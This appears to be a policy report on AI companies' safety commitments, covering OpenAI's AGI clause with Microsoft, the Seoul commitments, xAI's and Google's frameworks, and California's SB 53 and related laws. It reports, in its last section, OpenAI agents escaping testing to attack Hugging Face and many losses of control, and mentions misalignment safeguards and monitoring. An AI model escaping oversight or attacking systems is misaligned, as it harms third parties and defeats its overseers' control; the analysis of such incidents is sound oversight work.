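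OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it introduced in 2026 adds roughly 20 percent to the compute used to run the monitored models. Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it, because the estimate doesn't cover OpenAI's other computing. Monitoring today's models would clearly count as a safety effort under Altman's wording, but most of it probably wouldn't count under the original wording, which pledged compute for research on a problem that OpenAI had not yet solved. To check whether OpenAI has met either version, outsiders would need to know how much compute it had in July 2023, how much it has now and which work it counts as safety.

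## The definition of AGI in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can match or outperform people at most kinds of mental work. Starting in 2019, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The two companies changed the test for this in 2023 without telling the public, changed it again in October 2025, and appear to have dropped it in April 2026. OpenAI's president said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, but this probably had no effect on the contract.

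### The charter's definition and its promise

In its April 2018 charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such systems must work largely on their own and outperform people, not just match them, but they need not be conscious or think as people do.

The charter also contains a promise that depends on this definition. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. It promised this because it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. The two sides would agree on the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited this clause as one of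 the ways OpenAI had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

### A clause that looked harmless in 2019

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The contract became public only in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defines AGI almost exactly as OpenAI's charter does, but refers to a single "system" instead of "systems". A collection of specialised programs that together outperformed people might therefore have met the charter's definition but not the contract's.

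OpenAI's board could decide that the company had reached AGI and cut off Microsoft's access. The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

By 2025, Sam Altman believed OpenAI was close to being able to declare AGI, while Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, doubted that anyone could get there, according to Futurism's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft feared a premature declaration. That fear was reasonable, since OpenAI would have both made the decision and benefited from it.

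### The $100 billion test

The companies signed a new agreement in 2023 and did not publish it. In December 2024, The Information reported that, under this agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

Most of that sum was probably Microsoft's. A Microsoft memo from January 2023, disclosed at the Musk trial, set a target return of $92 billion on an investment of $13 billion. California Insider reports that the target was to rise with inflation, and by a further 20 percent a year from 2025. Even without inflation, four 20 percent increases would raise it to about $191 billion (92 × 1.2⁴). If the AGI test followed what investors were owed, the threshold for AGI would also have risen every year, for reasons unrelated to AI.

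The financial test sensibly protected Microsoft from losing the technology before OpenAI could pay its full return. But profit depends on prices, costs and competitors as well as on what a system can do, which makes it a strange way to define AGI. A system could easily meet the financial test without meeting the charter's definition, or the reverse.

Suppose OpenAI builds a system that outperforms people at most jobs, and several rivals release equally good ones within months. Competition pushes the price down to just above the cost of running the system. Customers pay OpenAI $200 billion a year, but its costs are $195 billion. The system meets the charter's definition of AGI, but at $5 billion in profit a year, OpenAI would need 20 years to reach the $100 billion that the financial test requires.

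Suppose that OpenAI never builds anything more advanced than a good assistant, which needs a person to give it instructions and check its work. If 500 million people pay $20 a month, revenue is $120 billion a year. With a profit margin of 25 percent, OpenAI would earn $30 billion a year, and its total profit would pass $100 billion in the fourth year. The assistant would then meet the financial test without being highly autonomous.

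It is unclear whether the assistant would have counted as AGI under the contract. Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI is turning its attention to ‘superintelligence’*, describes the profit figure as the companies' definition of AGI, which suggests that the assistant would have counted. The Decoder describes the figure as an extra condition, in addition to outperforming people at most commercially valuable work, in which case the assistant would not have counted. The wording "only when" fits The Decoder's account better. Accounts also differ on what Microsoft stood to lose. A source told The Information that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI.

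On either account, this was a quiet redefinition. OpenAI left the charter's definition on its website while its most important contract used a much more demanding test. Both companies had agreed to that test, so neither could complain. OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, so the new test could have postponed a contractual finding of AGI by years.

### An expert panel, and then no test

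The companies changed the process again on 28 October 2025, this time publicly. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure as a more conventional for-profit company, and could have lost as much as $10 billion if it did not finish by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse*. Microsoft used this leverage to get favorable terms. OpenAI (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would also keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI.

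A verified declaration would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods and, after some further payments, its share of OpenAI's revenue.

The panel took the final decision away from the company that would gain from it, which was a clear improvement. But it could only review a declaration OpenAI had already made, so it could stop OpenAI from declaring AGI too early, not too late. OpenAI's announcement also didn't say who would sit on the panel or which definition they would apply.

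In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement again. *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026) sets out the new terms. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its license through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive.

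| Agreement | What it measured | Who judged | What OpenAI gained from an early declaration | What Microsoft gained from a late one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Whether a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Control of its new technology | Continued access |
| 2023 | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | Reportedly OpenAI alone | The same, if Microsoft's access really would have ended | Continued access while it waited for its full return |
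| October 2025 | An unpublished definition | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Freedom from exclusivity, an end to sharing research methods and, in time, revenue | More years of all three |
| April 2026 | Apparently nothing | Nobody | Publicity | Apparently nothing |

Willison and The Verge both concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was gone. They are probably right, but OpenAI left readers to infer this, since the acronym AGI does not appear in the April announcement. The announcement also does not mention Microsoft's access to research methods, which under the October terms would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. If that term survived, a declaration of AGI could still end Microsoft's access several years early.

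The term "AGI" may also matter legally outside the contract, because OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Musk argued at trial that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, partly by violating that mission. The Information reports that the judge told the jury the case was about broken promises and barred both sides from discussing the dangers of AGI in detail.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

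OpenAI's leaders have used the term "AGI" more loosely as less money has depended on it. In January 2025 Altman wrote about AGI without saying whether he meant the charter's definition or the contract's. By August, Fortune was reporting that AI leaders who had earlier promoted AGI had changed their tone. That autumn, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay and the AI Buildout*, Altman grouped several goals together, saying the company was trying to build "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence".

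At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". His reply is the best public evidence that the clause is no longer in force, though it was a remark at a press briefing rather than contract text. The Next Web (2026) reported that Brockman personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI but left readers to decide. The same article gives OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems generally smarter than humans, which differs from the charter's definition.

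In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) found this flippant and argued that AGI had become a marketing term. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that Brockman gave no definition, test or standard of evidence. It cites Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out its own goals. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup and 99.9 percent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. The results are impressive but don't show whether Astra can outperform people at most paid work.

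Brockman's statement would have meant something different under each of the earlier agreements. If the board had agreed with him under the 2019 contract, Microsoft could have lost its access to Astra. Under the 2023 test, OpenAI, still years from its first expected profit, would have had to argue that its system could generate $100 billion. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the expert panel, and Microsoft's revenue share would have depended on the outcome. Brockman probably would not have spoken so casually under any of those agreements.

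### The case for giving up the word

AGI makes a poor milestone because people can disagree about every part of its definition. "Most" work could mean most tasks, most hours or most wages. The definition also leaves unclear whether physical work counts. In 2025, Fortune paraphrased the charter's definition as covering most economically valuable "cognitive tasks", which leaves out physical labor.

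This change could decide whether a system counts as AGI. Suppose desk work makes up 60 percent of all work by value, and a system outperforms people at 70 percent of it but can do no physical work. It outperforms people at 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 percent of all work. The system would be AGI if only cognitive tasks counted, but not under the charter. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, recalls the definition as covering *all* economically valuable work, which would be even harder to meet.

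The mix of economically valuable work can also change. Once a machine does a job cheaply, people may pay much less for it, so that job makes up a smaller share of the total. A system could keep improving while the work that still earns high prices is whatever it can't yet do.

Other definitions do not solve the problem. METR, in a note on the term, quotes a 1997 definition that covers industrial and military operations, and cites a 2023 Google DeepMind paper that divides AGI into five levels, the lowest of which requires only the ability of an unskilled person. Progress also seems to have been gradual. Forlini reports that Brockman once expected AGI to arrive all at once but now thinks it came piece by piece. If so, any single date for its arrival would be arbitrary, and a safety policy would do better to use narrower thresholds, such as OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement.

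### What would happen to the promise to help a rival

This is a good argument against making contracts or safeguards depend on AGI, but it doesn't justify dropping the promises OpenAI tied to the term. OpenAI and Microsoft negotiated a replacement for the AGI clause in their contract, but nobody has negotiated one for the charter's promise to assist a rival, because OpenAI made that promise to the public.

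If AGI is a "spiritual concept", nobody can show that a rival has a better-than-even chance of building it within two years, so OpenAI could never be held to its promise to stop competing. The promise also applies only if another project gets close to AGI before OpenAI does, so it has expired if Astra was the first AGI. Brockman's remarks at the launch support both readings.

The promise was weak to begin with, however. OpenAI would decide which projects were "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", and the charter doesn't cover a race in which several companies are equally close. The promise would also have been difficult to apply to a rival such as Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that "powerful AI", the term he prefers to AGI, could arrive by 2027. Someone who accepted that forecast in 2025 might have thought that a safety-conscious rival was within two years of AGI.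 But "could" doesn't mean that the chance is better than even, and OpenAI may have thought that it was just as close.

Even so, the promise was unusual because OpenAI made it without requiring anything of its competitors, whereas its latest proposal depends on them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree to limit how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards required before each step up. Such an agreement could do far more for safety than one company's promise to stand aside, if the companies ever sign it. They would first have to agree on how to measure how much smarter a system is than people, which is at least as hard as defining AGI.

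## The Seoul commitments, Google and xAI

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep within limits. Four more joined later. Twelve of the 20 have published a framework, but outsiders could test few of the thresholds. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, met the deadline with a draft that had placeholders for thresholds. Google released a leading model three weeks before publishing the model's safety report and said the release was only experimental.

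### What the companies signed

Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company had until the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, to publish its framework. The framework had to define thresholds at which severe risks from a model would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep the risks below them. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds. That promise covers training as well as release, much like Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause.

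However, the companies set their own thresholds, and the commitments name nobody to judge whether a company has complied. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a campaign group's briefing, acknowledges that the commitments were voluntary and that no jurisdiction enforced them. When a reporter asked the British government whether voluntary promises were enough, it replied that the agreements "speak for themselves", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Four developers had already agreed at the previous summit, in 2023, to let governments test models before release, but by April 2024 three of them had reportedly not yet given Britain's testing institute that access.

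### Twelve documents and very few tests

By March 2025, METR (2025) linked to frameworks from twelve developers, and its December list had the same twelve. So 60 percent of the signatories published something roughly on time. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists IBM, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai among the original signatories, but none of them is on METR's list. Some of them may have published looser statements that METR does not count.

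This count measures whether a company published a document. An outsider can test a threshold only if the company also states what it measures and where the limit is, and if the outsider is able to run the test. Most of the frameworks don't state a measure and a limit because they describe their thresholds only in words.

xAI's framework of August 2025 has one threshold that passes. A model must be dishonest in less than half of cases on MASK, a public test that checks whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Anyone with access to the model can check this, but a model that lied 49 percent of the time would pass. A threshold can be easy to test and still too weak to be of much use.

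### xAI's placeholders

xAI (2025) dated its first draft 10 February 2025, in time for the Paris summit. The draft covered only future models "not currently in development", so it applied to nothing that xAI had built or was building. It had eleven numerical thresholds, all of them placeholders such as "X%" with an example in brackets.

xAI promised an updated version within three months, which meant by 10 May. xAI (2025) issued the draft again on 20 February with the same promise, which on a generous reading moved the date to 20 May. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out the missed deadline, as Çelebi reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (2025). In July xAI released a new model, Grok 4, without a safety report. The final framework from xAI (2025) came out on 20 August, three months late even by the later date, and does not mention the delay.

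| | Draft, February 2025 | Final version, August 2025 | Revision, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Only those not yet in development | Current models | Frontier models |
| Thresholds | Eleven placeholders | Two numbers | No numbers in the rules for accepting a risk |
| Rule on safeguards | Adequate "only if" scores are within the thresholds | The need for some safeguards "may depend" on scores | xAI goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable |
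| If running a system makes a catastrophe much likelier | xAI "would" shut it down | xAI "may" shut it down | xAI "may" shut it down |

The final version was better than the draft in several ways. It applied to models people were using. xAI wrote that it had put its security measures in place, whereas in the draft it had only stated an intention to do so. xAI also described filters that block help with five steps in making biological or chemical weapons, such as getting around controls on the sale of restricted materials.

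But xAI had also changed what it measured. The draft's misuse thresholds limited a model's scores on tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, and the examples were fairly strict. xAI's example limit on a test of practical virology was 15 percent, while the best models of January 2025 scored 35.4 percent. A knowledgeable model could have met that limit only with safeguards that kept it from answering. The final version instead requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Measuring refusals is sensible, but the questions come from xAI's internal test, so outsiders can't repeat it. The final version also dropped the draft's two placeholders for cyberattack skills without adding a numerical replacement.

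A limit of 1 in 20 may also be looser than it sounds. Suppose a user keeps rewording a forbidden request, and each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of getting an answer. After 14 attempts, the chance of at least one answer is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and xAI might block the user first, but a determined attacker would try more than once.

In June 2026 xAI adopted a rule closer to the Seoul promise (xAI, 2026). The company will develop, release or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a margin of safety. But it gives no figure for acceptable risk, and xAI makes the final decision by overall judgment. The company's duty is now stronger than in 2025, when it had two numbers and a weak duty to act on them, but outsiders would find it very hard to show that xAI had broken it.

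### Was the "experimental" Gemini a release?

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, Google's name for a system card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, pointed to three sets of promises that the release appeared to break: the Seoul commitments, a July 2023 promise to the White House to publish reports on major new models, and a similar code drawn up by the G7 countries, which Google agreed to in October 2023.

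On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no card because the release was "experimental". She added that Google had already run safety tests and would publish a card when it launched the production version. According to TIME, Google had made the model available days earlier to all its hundreds of millions of free users. Google published the first card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It had only a brief section on safety tests, and Fortune quoted a governance expert who called it "meager". Google added 17 pages of detailed results on 28 April.

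Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published seven weeks before the model came out, already contained a definition that fit this explanation. For models that reached a dangerous level, it required an approved argument that the safeguards were adequate before "general availability deployment". A footnote limited this term to public releases "intended for production use" and without significant limits on users. An experimental release could therefore fall outside the rule no matter how many people had access. Google's promise at Seoul to assess risks before "deploying" a model did not limit the term in this way.

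| Seoul promise | If the March release was a deployment | If only the production launch was |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deploying | Kept, if Google's account of its internal tests is right | Kept, on the same condition |
| Report publicly on the assessment | Late by 22 days, or 34 for the detailed results | Kept |
| Explain what part governments and other outsiders played | Not explained until August | Still not explained in the reports published by June |

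The ordinary meaning of "deploy" covers a model that hundreds of millions of people can use, and labeling it "experimental" does not prevent misuse. Still, the commitments set no date for the public report, so calling it late assumes it was due by the time the public could use the model. PauseAI describes the late report only as a violation of the spirit of the commitments, but has a stronger case on the third promise, which does not depend on what counts as a deployment. Reporters had asked Google directly whether government institutes had tested the model, and the company had not answered.

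On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter published by PauseAI. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the parliamentarians asked the company to define deployment as the point when the public gets access. They also wanted safety reports on a fixed timetable, the names of outside testers and the dates of their tests.

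Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5. It told TIME that three private organizations had also examined the model, but that it had given the institute access only after the March release. Under the Seoul text, companies are to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", which allows testing after release, although a test that starts then cannot inform the decision to release the model.

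Other companies have also published safety reports late. OpenAI published its report on Deep Research 22 days after releasing the tool in February 2025. PauseAI's British director told TIME that the group had focused on Google because its AI laboratory, DeepMind, is in London.

### How Google's framework changed

Google changed the rule behind the dispute soon after the letter. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), dated 22 September, requires a review of safeguards before any "external deployment" of a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines external deployment as a release to anyone outside Google. It lets Google skip the capability assessment only for low-risk releases, which are small and private. The March 2025 release of Gemini 2.5 Pro would have counted as an external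 deployment under this definition. Neither version sets a deadline for publishing a model card.

The letter may have had nothing to do with the change, since three weeks is a short time to rewrite such a policy. Google did not advertise the change, so companies can evidently leave improvements out of their announcements too. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which announced version 3.0, mentioned reviews before external launches as something Google already did.

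Google calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. The level for AI that speeds up AI research has changed with almost every version, and so have two of Google's other rules.

| Version | Level for faster AI research | If safeguards are not ready | If rivals do not act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | A model could speed up research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress | Google "would" stop release or development, or add other protocols | No provision |
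| 2.0, February 2025 | A model can speed up, or has sped up, AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | The response "may" include a stop | Google's adoption of the framework "may depend" on theirs |
| 3.0, September 2025 | A model has substantially sped up progress from historical rates | No explicit stop, but no release until Google approves the safeguards | Weaker safeguards elsewhere can justify weaker ones at Google |
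| 3.1, April 2026 | Same | Same | Same |

The change from tripling to doubling in version 2.0 was probably small, since tripling the pace of algorithmic progress alone can double the overall pace. Google changed more in version 3.0, removing the figure and the baseline years and applying the level only once a model "has been used" to speed up progress. The first version (Google DeepMind, 2024) based the level on what a model could do if a laboratory used it widely, which would give an earlier warning.

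Google made a similar edit to one of its levels for cyberattacks. In version 2.0, the level described a model that cut the cost of serious attacks by at least a factor of ten, compared with 2024 technology. In version 3.0, the model must provide "sufficient uplift" to cause additional severe harm. Flynn and colleagues wrote that Google had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the most critical threats. The new definitions may match those threats better, but outsiders would find them harder to test. In version 1.0, Google had also aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training, but it dropped this aim from later versions.

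Other changes made the framework stricter. The level for fully automated AI research first required a model to do the work at "a fraction" of human labor costs. Since version 3.0, roughly equal costs have been enough, so a model can reach the level sooner. Version 2.0 recommended a specific level of security for each dangerous ability, which Google had postponed in 2024. Version 3.0 added a level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework, and extended the review of safeguards to large-scale internal use of models that speed up AI research.

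Version 3.1 introduced "tracked" capability levels, which call for safeguards at a lower level of danger, and raised the recommended security against misuse. It also has the framework's first itemized change log. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a staff member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls the update a meaningful improvement. But it objects that Google does not explain how "significant" harm, which defines the new levels, differs from "severe" harm, or who at the company can block a release. The change log also omits the exemption for low-risk releases and the removal of a level for models that could undermine human control even while monitored.

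The rule about rivals has become narrower since version 2.0, when Google could in principle have cited other companies' inaction as a reason not to adopt any of the framework. Google removed that sentence but loosened a related one at the same time. Under version 2.0, it could lower its recommended security if a model was no more capable than widely available ones that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. Since version 3.0, it can do so if comparable public models have weaker security. Google need only match the security of similar models, whereas OpenAI must stay more protective than a careless rival.

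## Laws that hold companies to their published frameworks

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. These laws make it riskier for a company to break a promise or lie about keeping it. But a company can still write a weak framework, or weaken a strong one, as long as it publishes the change. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over AI agents that had escaped from testing, the state relied on older laws against deception and public nuisance.

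### What SB 53 requires

A promise on a company's website is usually not legally binding, because the public gave nothing in return for it. A legislature can change this by making it unlawful for a company to break its own published rules. Williams and Freund note that the companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, counting any later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

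| Duty | What the company must do | What the law leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Describe how it sets thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of internal use | How strict any of this must be |
| Comply with it | Follow its own framework | Who settles an ambiguous clause before a case reaches court |
| Publish changes | Post the new text and a justification within 30 days of a "material modification" | What counts as material, and whether the reason must be a good one |
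| Report on new models | Publish summaries of its risk assessments no later than release | How detailed the summaries must be |
| Avoid false statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance | How much a company must check before a mistake counts as reasonable and so exempt |

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the statute does not define "material modification". The statute defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Under that definition, Google would have found it hard to delay its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the release experimental, since hundreds of millions of people could use the model.

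A large developer that breaks its framework, makes a false statement or fails to publish a required document faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Even for the smallest company in this group, $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The statute does not state whether a breach that lasts for months counts as one violation or many.

Only California's attorney general can sue for these penalties, so customers, competitors and watchdog groups can complain but cannot enforce a framework. SB 53 lets employees sue if a company retaliates against them for reporting a violation, but only if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing the group. California's general whistleblower law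 still applies to everyone else, so the gap is smaller than that title suggests.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also applies to developers with revenue above $500 million. It will require them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California normally allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A first violation in New York carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

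Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, adds an outside check. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Under SB 53, a company only has to describe how it uses third parties and disclose how much they were involved in assessing each model. An auditor could discover that a company never built a safeguard it promised. But if the audit covers only compliance with the company's own framework, a company with an undemanding framework will pass easily.

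The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Companies can show that they meet these duties by signing a code of practice, whose safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Signatories must keep a changelog of how and why they changed their frameworks, and must write safety and security reports on their models. The EU requires companies to disclose information directly to regulators, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes, while California relies mainly on publication. Regulators can read material that a company would keep from competitors, but the public then has to trust the regulators' judgment. California also keeps some reports confidential, including employees' reports of violations, companies' reports of critical safety incidents, and the summaries of risks from internal use that large developers must normally send the state every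 three months. From 2027 the state will report each year on the incidents, but only in anonymized and aggregated form.

### How to loosen a threshold legally

Suppose a company's framework requires strict safeguards before it releases any model that scores at least 40 percent on a test of laboratory work with viruses. A new model scores 46 percent, and the safeguards will take three more months to build. On 1 March the company raises the threshold to 60 percent. On 20 March it posts the new framework and explains that ordinary textbooks turned out to answer many of the test questions. On 25 March it releases the model with a report that gives the score and correctly states that the model is below the threshold.

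The company has complied with SB 53 because it has a published framework, follows it, and posted and justified the change within 30 days. But the change removed a delay that would have held the release back until about June. The statute does not require the new threshold to be as protective as the old one, or anyone outside the company to approve it.

The law still makes quiet redefinition harder. In this example, the public learns about the change and the reason for it five days before the release. This falls a little short of an open revision, because the company does not have to print the old text next to the new or explain what the change permits.

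The 30-day period could also let the company release a model before publishing the threshold change that allows it. The company could change the threshold on 1 March, release the model on 10 March and post the new framework on 31 March. For three weeks, the only public framework would prohibit the release. The attorney general could argue that a company must obey its published text, and that calling the model "below the threshold" misled readers who knew only the old threshold. Those are good arguments, but the statute does not clearly settle the question.

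The company's justification for the new threshold creates more legal risk than the threshold itself. If its staff still thought 40 percent was the right level and raised it only because the safeguards were late, the explanation about textbooks could be a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. The attorney general would probably need internal messages or a witness to prove this. A company that openly wrote that it had raised the threshold to keep up with competitors would face much less legal risk, since SB 53 does not prohibit raising a threshold for a bad reason.

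### Anthropic's separate compliance document

A company can also keep its best-known promises out of the document it writes for regulators. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary, and in version 3.4 (2026) it declines to adopt "any specific statutory definition" of catastrophic risk. It addresses the specific thresholds set by laws such as SB 53 in separate documents.

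Anthropic's stated reason is to keep the policy focused on its central measures against the risks it considers most important, "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face". Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" more narrowly than SB 53 does, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. Under SB 53, the term covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage, if a model contributed in one of several listed ways. A cyberattack could easily meet SB 53's definition without coming close to Anthropic's.

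The drawback is that the state may not be able to enforce the policy that people read and argue about. If Anthropic failed to get an outside review that its voluntary policy required, it could argue that it had broken no law because the compliance document contained no such promise. A court might reject that argument, because SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and the voluntary policy fits that description fairly well. The law's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk also applies to every document a company publishes. OpenAI has had a similar arrangement since May 2026, when it published its Frontier Governance Framework alongside the Preparedness Framework.

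### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of one clause

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect, and concerned how to interpret an unchanged framework. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment for models with High cyber abilities, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

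The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had caught xAI's missed deadline, said OpenAI did not appear to have these safeguards in place before the release. The group holds that a High rating for cybersecurity alone requires them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI reads the clause as requiring them only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said the requirement did not apply because GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

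OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. It also said that the model had completed its full testing process and that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53. Nathan Calvin, then at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. The group also doubted the finding on autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

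OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. On cybersecurity, OpenAI wrote in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the High threshold, but treated it as High anyway. It therefore chose more safeguards when in doubt about cyber ability and fewer when in doubt about autonomy. The evidence on autonomy may have been stronger, but on OpenAI's reading, its judgment about autonomy removed the duty.

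The dispute also shows that a company can avoid SB 53's rule on changes by calling a new condition a clarification, unless a court disagrees. If the safety report added a condition, it arguably modified the framework, and OpenAI had 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons. But OpenAI had no change to justify if the clause always meant what the company says it did.

The statute's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith applies to the ban on false statements but not to the duty to comply with a framework. If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have breached its framework even if it sincerely believed it had complied, although its sincerity might reduce the penalty.

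The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. It does not appear to have announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex since then, so no court has ruled on which reading is right. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

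### Why California sued under older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, acted on a much more serious incident, the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's experimental models. His office opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). It sued on 16 November.

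According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. The state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments while breaking its internal policies. OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing.

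The caption of the state's complaint against OpenAI cites only California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, although SB 53 seems meant to punish a company for breaking its own policies, at least if they were part of a published framework. The state may have chosen the older laws for their remedies. SB 53 provides for a civil penalty when a company breaks its framework, but the state also wants court orders that would make OpenAI change how it tests models. SB 53 leaves the older remedies available because its duties add to those under existing law.

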